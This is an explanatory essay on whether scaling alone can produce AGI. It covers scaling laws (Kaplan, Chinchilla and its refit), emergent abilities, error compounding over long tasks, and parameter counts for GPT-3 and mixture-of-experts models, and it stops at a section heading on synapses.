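# Is scale alone enough for artificial general intelligence? The scaling hypothesis and the case against 100-billion-parameter transformers

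## What does the claim that scale is enough say?

The scaling hypothesis is the view that neural networks become more intelligent mainly by having more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more training data and more computation. Its boldest supporters expect scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Critics reply that AGI needs something that scaling will not supply. The dispute took its present shape after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Some critics still aim their objections at models of about that size.

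### What a transformer language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. A program then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a thousand-word essay takes at least a thousand runs.

The transformer is the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention first adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each list, so the list for the word "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the top layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute the probabilities for the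 next token.

Parameters are the numbers that determine what attention and the small networks do to their inputs. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them. GPT-3 uses essentially all of its parameters to process each token. A newer design, the mixture of experts, uses only some of them for each token, called the active parameters. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total and active parameter counts, and anyone comparing it with GPT-3 has to choose which to use.

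Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. As the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the model predicts the next item of a text, a formula measures the error, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters, and the process repeats. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer, such as the word that follows "the cat jumped on the". A model's loss is its average error in these predictions, so lower is better. Researchers measure it on text they kept out of training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes.

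Developers now usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model then learns from its own attempts as well as from the human-written text used in pretraining. Developers can also increase inference compute, the computation the trained model uses to answer. With more of it, the model can write out a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that it can read back before it answers, or attempt the same problem many times.

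Part of the dispute concerns the limits of computers in general, and the standard model for studying those limits is the Turing machine. Alan Turing described it in 1936 as a device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine can compute it. Transformers run on ordinary chips, so whatever they compute is Turing-computable.

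### From "The Bitter Lesson" to "The Game is Over!"

Supporters of scale often start from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but the gains level off and a general method that can use more computation overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar histories. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

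The essay contains nothing about transformers or AGI. Its lesson is comparative: over the long run general methods beat hand-crafted ones. It does not follow that any particular general method will go all the way, and a better learner could replace the transformer without embarrassing Sutton at all. (He later became a critic of language models himself.)

After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned the lesson into a forecast about language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2, that its design was already old, and that it was trained only to predict the next word of internet text. Yet it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its input, though OpenAI had not built it to do so. Gwern had expected the returns to size to start fading by about 100 billion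 parameters, but GPT-3 was well above that size and its loss kept falling as before. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, which was only twice the estimated compute for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero.

Gwern argued that a model trained to predict text would learn most of what people mean by understanding from the last small improvements in its predictions. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Once it has learned how frequent the letters and spaces are, it needs about 5, and with a vocabulary and some spelling it needs 3 to 4. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. As a model approaches that level, what it still has to learn is rare and difficult. A model that always picked the right pronoun for "Janelle" would beat one that guessed between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character.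 Fixing other errors, such as a living character who is dead ten sentences later without explanation or ice cream that melts in the freezer, would improve the score by even less. Gwern argued that to remove these errors, a model has to represent causes, physical facts and what other people believe.

This argument is about an ideal predictor, and it does not show whether real training gets anywhere near the ideal. Gwern admitted that it had long struck him as something like a magic trick. The necessary text might not exist, the models might be far too small, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 persuaded him that the method worked in practice, but he said that neither he nor anyone else knew what abilities a further 30 per cent cut in loss would bring.

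Two years later, in May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A columnist at The Next Web compared it to a games console with 600 titles stored on it. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter on 14 May with the slogan: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then listed what remained to be done and wrote that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI.

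Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, answered De Freitas at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and argued that persistent errors of comprehension might call for a fundamental rethink. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a colleague of De Freitas at DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

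### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The name "scaling hypothesis" is used for two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weak scaling hypothesis is only that loss, a measure of prediction error, keeps falling predictably as models, data and compute grow. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin express this as a power law, in which loss falls as a power of the compute used for training. The strong scaling hypothesis is that general cognitive ability also keeps rising with scale until it reaches AGI, without a fundamentally new method.

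Rushing and Gomez-Lavin word the strong version differently, as the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting, since few people would care about the loss if it had no connection with ability. They consider the strong one interesting but not falsifiable, because its supporters do not say in advance which abilities will appear, or when. This criticism is fair when the hypothesis is worded their way. Tying the hypothesis to AGI only partly solves the problem. A scaled-up system that reached AGI would settle the question, but if one fell short, a supporter could always answer that it was not yet big enough. The hypothesis can be falsified only if its supporters name a scale and an ability beforehand.

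Gwern's terms differ partly from the ones used here. His strong scaling hypothesis, which is close to the one above, is that if researchers find an architecture that scales and train ever larger networks, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to handle all the tasks and data. His "weak scaling hypothesis" is the view he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, that AGI requires researchers to find the right algorithms piece by piece, more or less replicating a mammalian brain module by module, with scale then making each piece powerful. This view is unrelated to loss curves, so one can accept that the curves fall and reject the research programme, or the reverse.

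### Three readings of "scale alone"

Even with the strong hypothesis fixed, the word "alone" can exclude more or less.

The *pretraining-only* reading is that AGI will come from a bigger pretraining run of the same architecture. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis came close to this view three days after de Freitas's thread, in a post that The Next Web reproduced. He wrote that he was forming the opinion that scale might be all one needs, "possibly even for general intelligence", if one converts everything to tokens and predicts the next token.

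On the *whole-recipe* reading, the extra compute can go into any part of how systems are now built, including reinforcement learning (RL) and inference as well as pretraining. If a model improved because its developers gave it ten times more RL, or let it reason ten times longer, that would be evidence for this reading and against the first.

The *scale-plus-improvement* reading also allows ordinary algorithmic progress, such as better data, more efficient attention and a longer memory, but holds that no new paradigm is needed. Marcus addressed this version later in 2022, when he described the hypothesis as AGI from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". Marcus (2025) attacked a narrower premise, that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that train the models). Evidence that refutes the narrower claim may not refute the broader one.

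De Freitas accepted the loosest reading and rejected the strictest. His thread, which The Next Web printed in full, is the best-known statement of faith in scale, but it asked for more than bigger models. He also wanted models that were safer, more efficient with compute and faster at producing output, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He said that these problems needed research, and gave as his example S4, a way of processing long sequences that differs from the transformer's attention. If he had thought a larger copy of GPT-3 was enough, he would have had no use for S4. Marcus conceded that the name he had coined was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough.

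Gwern doesn't claim that scaling up GPT is enough on its own either. Asked whether GPT was part of AGI, he answered that it was a big part but not the whole picture. He described a future system that combined a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on video and robotics as well as text, with an agent that learned and planned over thousands of tasks.

The loosest reading is the easiest to defend, but nobody has said where ordinary improvement stops. If S4 counts as ordinary, almost any change to the architecture might too, and a supporter could call each new invention an ordinary improvement once it had worked. A critic could call the same invention a new paradigm, so both could cite the same machine, one to confirm the hypothesis and the other to refute it.

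### What would count as AGI?

The meaning of AGI also varies. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. To make this measurable, they took ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the score, and 100 per cent means AGI. The score does not cover physical skills or economic value. Marcus is a co-author, so this is not a definition that enthusiasts for scale devised to suit themselves.

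GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10 and mathematics from 4 to 10, while speed stayed at 3. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring and retaining new information, stayed at 0. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which gives GPT-5's score as 58 per cent, states that the total is a plain average. A system could therefore reach 90 per cent and still be unable to retain anything it had learned since training. The totals measure how far general ability had risen by 2025, but they don't establish that scale caused the rise, because the two models differ in more than size.

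Other definitions are based on work. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) defines AGI as a system that can function as an above-average worker in many industries, counting only remote jobs so that robotics is not required. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a far more demanding definition: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast year was 2050.

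Some people also think AGI arrived some time ago. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model Astra might bring AGI or something close to it, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, asked several researchers what the term meant. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that generality came with language. He and Peter Norvig had declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagreed. He thought a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

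The definition of AGI can decide the question before anyone looks at a model. If generality in Agüera y Arcas's sense is enough, then large-scale next-token prediction has already produced AGI, and even the pretraining-only version of the claim is true. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether more scale can raise a memory score that did not change between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The institute's definition leaves the question open, perhaps for decades. By Bach's standard, scale could hardly be enough, because needing to read the whole internet counts against a system.

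Forecasts show the same sensitivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters ...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker declines to say whether scaling will reach AGI. He calls the question "probably ill-conceived" because he thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless. His complaint is reasonable against anyone who has not specified the tasks, but it goes too far against those who have, such as Hendrycks and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

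### The argument against 100-billion-parameter transformers

Critics of models in GPT-3's size class often state their objection as a single claim, that such a model could never be generally intelligent. This objection contains three separate premises.

1. About 100 billion parameters are too few for general intelligence.
2. The transformer architecture, at any size, computes too little for general intelligence.
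3. A transformer can do nothing beyond what a Turing machine can do, and general intelligence requires more than that.

Therefore no transformer of about 100 billion parameters can be an AGI.

This is a reconstruction, and no single author is responsible for the whole of it. Premises 1 and 2 are close to two of the doubts that Gwern raised about his own position in 2020: that the models might be too small, and that abstraction might need a different architecture.

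Any one of the premises would be enough for the conclusion, so a rebuttal has to refute all three. They differ in how much they would rule out. Premise 1 is compatible with the scaling hypothesis. If 100 billion parameters are too few, the obvious remedy is a larger model, and Gwern, who hoped for models 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, could have accepted the premise. Premise 2 contradicts the pretraining-only reading, because the remedy would be a different design. It may be compatible with looser readings, depending on whether a chain of thought or outside tools add the computation that a single pass through the layers lacks. Premise 3 would exclude every program on every ordinary computer, so if it is true, the number of parameters and the architecture do not matter.

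Each premise also requires a claim about transformers and a claim about general intelligence. The claims about transformers are fairly easy to support, since one can count parameters and prove theorems about layers. It is much harder to show how many parameters, or what kind of computation, general intelligence needs. This difference is extreme in premise 3. Hardly anyone disputes that transformers compute only Turing-computable functions, so the premise depends on whether minds perform hypercomputation, meaning that they compute functions no Turing machine can.

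A 2022 article at The Next Web makes a claim close to premise 3. Its author suggested that brains may be quantum systems, and that intelligence would then struggle to emerge from "a classical, binary system". He offered no evidence for this, and it would not establish premise 3 even if it were true. A standard quantum computer can solve some problems faster than an ordinary one, but a Turing machine could compute all the same functions, given enough time.

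## What do scaling laws predict about ability?

Most of the evidence for the weak scaling hypothesis comes from two sets of experiments, one at OpenAI in 2020 and one at DeepMind in 2022. Both groups trained many fairly small transformers, recorded the loss each one reached and fitted a scaling law, a formula for predicting the loss of models nobody has trained yet. The strong hypothesis is about ability, though, and neither group showed how to predict ability from loss.

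### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured loss in nats, as the natural logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the test text. A model with a loss of 2 nats is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4).

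With enough data and training, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The same kind of formula fitted the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. These trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, which encouraged supporters of scale. But the exponents are small. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent, and each further 11 per cent reduction takes another tenfold increase. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

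Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so total compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens. The same compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. They advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

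### Why Chinchilla changed the advice

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that existing large models had been trained on far too little text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. For every budget, a middle size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. This experiment and two other estimation methods all indicated that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter.

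Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attribute the disagreement partly to how training runs were scheduled. During a run, the adjustments to the parameters get smaller, on a schedule that suits the run's planned length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated losses partway through a run as the results of shorter runs. A run designed to stop at that point would have done better, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this error biased the advice towards larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models in their own experiments, mostly above 500 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. Their explanation is disputed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Porian and colleagues later traced the discrepancy to other choices: whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, how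 long a run takes to build up to full-sized adjustments, and whether researchers tune the training settings separately for each model size.

DeepMind tested the new advice against its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on most tests. These were the only two comparable runs at large scale, but they showed that parameter count alone is a poor measure of how far a model has been scaled.

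Better data can lower the optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, without counting the cost of running the model. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because each answer then costs less.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

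L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Nobody can be certain of a stranger's next word, and E estimates this unpredictability in text. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Adding parameters or data shrinks only the corresponding term.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 406.4 / (10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.074. The data term is 410.7 / (2 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.148. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.91. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.80.

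These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the DeepMind graphs and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the DeepMind researchers confirmed, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the data term. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which strengthens the practical advice because it agrees with the other two methods.

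| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.69 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 |
| Published | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.69 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.80 |
| Corrected | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.82 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |
| Corrected | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.82 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 |

Both versions predict that 100 times the compute removes about half of the loss above the floor, or slightly more. Their floors differ by 0.13, which is more than the reduction in loss that either predicts from the hundredfold increase. If the corrected fit is right, no model of any size could reach a loss as low as 1.80 on this kind of text. Both calculations extrapolate well beyond the data, since the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters, and both assume that 20 trillion suitable tokens exist.

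The formula also helps assess the complaint that 100 billion parameters are too few. For a model with GPT-3's parameter and token counts, the published constants give a parameter term of 0.06 and a data term of 0.25. The corrected constants lower the data term to 0.13, still more than twice the parameter term. GPT-3's loss was therefore limited more by the amount of training text than by the number of parameters. An infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have had a loss only about 0.06 lower.

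### The missing step from loss to ability

Scaling laws don't determine what a model with a loss of 1.88 can do that a model with a loss of 1.96 can't. Loss is an average over all tokens, so very different changes can lower it by the same amount. A drop of 0.08 nats could mean that the model gives every correct token about 8 per cent more probability. It could also mean that on one token in a hundred, the probability the model gives the correct token has risen from 1 in 3,000 to nearly 1, while the rest haven't changed. The model might have learned to do algebra in the second case, but only become slightly better at matching style in the first.

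Chinchilla and Gopher show how loosely loss and ability are connected. The scaling-law formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 1 to 3 per cent below Gopher's, depending on the constants, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as "nost", identified the gap in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post breaks the case for reaching AGI by scaling language models into four steps:

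1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the true unpredictability of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Ability rises fast enough, as loss falls, to matter in practice.

Nost accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Even if enough scale would turn a language model into an AGI, that might take ten times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. Most of the abilities people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Scaling laws support step 1, and Gwern's argument about ideal prediction supports step 3, but neither establishes how much intelligence a given reduction in loss would add.

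Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was visibly cleverer than GPT-2. Nost thought this comparison was unreliable because researchers had tested both models by prompting. A larger model is better both at inferring the task from the prompt and at doing the task, and the score combines the two. On most tasks in its launch paper, GPT-3 did about as well from a prompt as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller, did after some training on the task, so small models might have had these abilities all along.

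The post also forecast that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning. By November 2021 its author no longer endorsed everything in the post, and GPT-5's full marks in mathematics on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised count strongly against the forecast. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-3 in more than size, so its score doesn't establish step 4 for pretraining alone.

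### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which ability did not rise smoothly with scale, so extrapolating from small models would have failed to predict how larger ones performed. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, scores stay near chance as compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climb steeply. GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Writing out a chain of thought helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with nearly half as much compute as GPT-3 or more.

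One case from Wei and colleagues counts against inferring a flaw in the architecture from a failed test. GPT-3, given one example in the prompt, scored at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected its design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same one-directional design, later beat chance. The wording of the prompts may have been partly responsible for GPT-3's failure, since nost considered them very poor. Wei and colleagues didn't treat the scale at which a model passes such a test as fixed, because better data or training can lower it. They also listed dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 still did no better than chance.

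A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. On a test that accepts only perfect answers, the model scores p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent. The scoring rule makes a gradual improvement in arithmetic look like a sudden jump. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, the share of correct digits rose smoothly with model size.

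This explains addition well, but not everything on the list. Wei and colleagues had already considered the idea and pointed out that several jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation directly on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Besides counting correct answers, it measured the probability that the model gave to the right choice, which can rise by any amount, however small. This probability also stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on continuous measures even in small models, though some of these concern features such as vocabulary and word length, which have little to do with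 reasoning.

Giving partial credit also has limits as a way to measure ability. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for nine right digits out of ten, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the better measure of that ability. Schaeffer and colleagues did show that a score of zero can conceal steady progress. This weakens any argument that models will never do a task because they fail at it now, but it also gives sceptics a fairer test. If performance doesn't rise with scale even on a continuous measure, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, supporters of scaling can only hope for a sudden jump.

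### How far small runs predict large ones

Recent work has made predictions of loss more reliable, but predictions of ability only slightly so. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. Success depended on how thoroughly they tuned the settings of each training run, such as how much each step adjusts the model. They found no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Even then, the law was reliable only near the data it was fitted to. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the curves agreed at small sizes but levelled off at very different losses. The two Chinchilla fits disagree because of the same weakness.

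Scaling laws have a worse record at predicting performance on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite their 2025 finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably. On some of the others, performance jumps, declines with scale, or declines before improving. A careful choice of metric removes only part of this irregularity.

More encouragingly, models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when they have equal loss. Lourie and colleagues, who credit this finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), confirmed it on a few tests for two variants of the transformer. A researcher comparing two designs can therefore choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities come with that loss. However, developers change their training data from one model to the next, and equal loss then no longer predicts equal abilities.

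It also doesn't supply step 4 of nostalgebraist's argument. If two models have the same loss, testing one shows roughly what the other can do, but someone has to train the first model to that loss. The tests also have to be easy enough for small models to score above chance, which excludes most of the abilities that separate today's systems from AGI. Developers can thus use scaling laws to predict the loss of their next pretraining run, but the case for AGI at some particular scale still rests on extrapolating from past gains in ability.

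### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of language models, argued more generally in 2023 that even very accurate models must fail at long tasks. If a model gets each step of its answer right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If the argument holds, a slightly lower loss will not solve the problem, because p^n approaches zero as n grows for any p below 1.

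Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the same formula round. They asked how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to one half. Setting p^n = 0.5 gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, that length rises to about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, makes the feasible task ten times longer. For small error rates, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. LeCun is right that the chance of success falls exponentially with length when accuracy is fixed, but scale changes the accuracy, and no finite task requires perfect accuracy.

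The formula does not give the amount of scale needed to halve the errors. If errors per step fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, the hundredfold increase in compute from the worked example would only about double the horizon. Nobody has shown that errors follow loss in this way. When Sinha and colleagues wrote, the horizons measured on real software tasks were doubling about every seven months, which suggests a faster rate, but those systems were also improving in ways other than scale.

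Both uses of the formula assume that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. If it had kept a constant 99 per cent chance of success at each step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

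Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a run of errors with another error. In this respect, the models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Larger models lasted longer before failing, but they still tended to follow bad examples.

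Letting models reason before answering fixed the problem. Without chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, did over 100 and GPT-5 did over 2,100. This reasoning comes from RL and extra inference compute, so the result supports the whole-recipe reading of "scale alone" better than the pretraining-only one.

Self-correction also extends a model's horizon. If a model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent and its horizon rises from 69 steps back to 693. Restarting the whole task is less efficient. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.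 For a task of 1,000 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, a model would need about 16,000 attempts for a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. Checking along the way takes far less work. Suppose a perfect checker inspects the work after every ten steps and the model redoes any block that fails. Each block succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, so the model needs to attempt about 111 blocks, on average, to complete the task's 100.

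The total work now grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially. People complete long projects in much the same way, despite making mistakes at every stage. The calculation assumes a reliable checker, though. Code with good tests comes close to having one, but a model writing a business plan has to judge its own work, and the errors it overlooks will still compound.

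## Is 100 billion parameters too few?

GPT-3 was not an AGI, and critics who think 100 billion parameters are too few can blame its size. They usually point to the human brain, which has far more connections than GPT-3 has parameters. A more direct test is to compare GPT-3 with later models of about the same size. If those models can do much that GPT-3 couldn't, something other than its parameter count limited it.

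### Where GPT-3's parameters are

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The width, d, is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. These two figures determine almost all of its parameter count.

In each layer, attention uses four grids of parameters, each with d rows and d columns, so it has 4d² parameters. The small neural network that follows expands each token's list to 4d numbers and then shrinks it back to d. This takes two grids of 4d² parameters each, or 8d² in all. A layer therefore has 12d² parameters, and the whole stack has

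12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

Most of the remaining billion or so belong to a table that turns each of about 50,000 possible tokens into its first list of numbers. This table makes up less than 1 per cent of GPT-3, so counting it makes little difference at 100 billion parameters, but it makes up about a third of the smallest model in the paper, which has 125 million. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their counts because, without it, models with different numbers of layers followed a single trend. Hoffmann and colleagues included it, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

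Models with the same number of parameters can have different shapes. For example, quadrupling the number of layers and halving the width leaves the parameter count unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape had little effect on loss, but it may affect ability. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a paper from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes models made narrower and deeper because deeper models reasoned better. The models also have more attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. The extra heads did not lower the training loss, but they consistently raised scores on MMLU and another reasoning benchmark. Lourie and colleagues confirmed that models with the same data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so this result is an exception.

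### Total and active parameters

In a mixture of experts, each layer has many small networks, called experts, instead of one. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a full breakdown for two such models, both open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and every token passes through 4 experts per layer.

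The experts hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. The model uses 4/128 of these, or 3.6 billion, to process each token. Attention adds 1.0 billion, and the table that converts the last list of numbers into probabilities for the next token adds 0.6 billion, for a total of about 5.1 billion active parameters.

GPT-3 has 1.5 times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-120b and 34 times as many active ones. The total determines how much memory a model takes up, and the active count determines how much arithmetic it does per token. The claim that 100 billion parameters are too few therefore depends on which count the critic means. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has 1,043 billion parameters in total but only 32 billion active ones, so it is smaller than GPT-3 by active parameters.

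### Are synapses like parameters?

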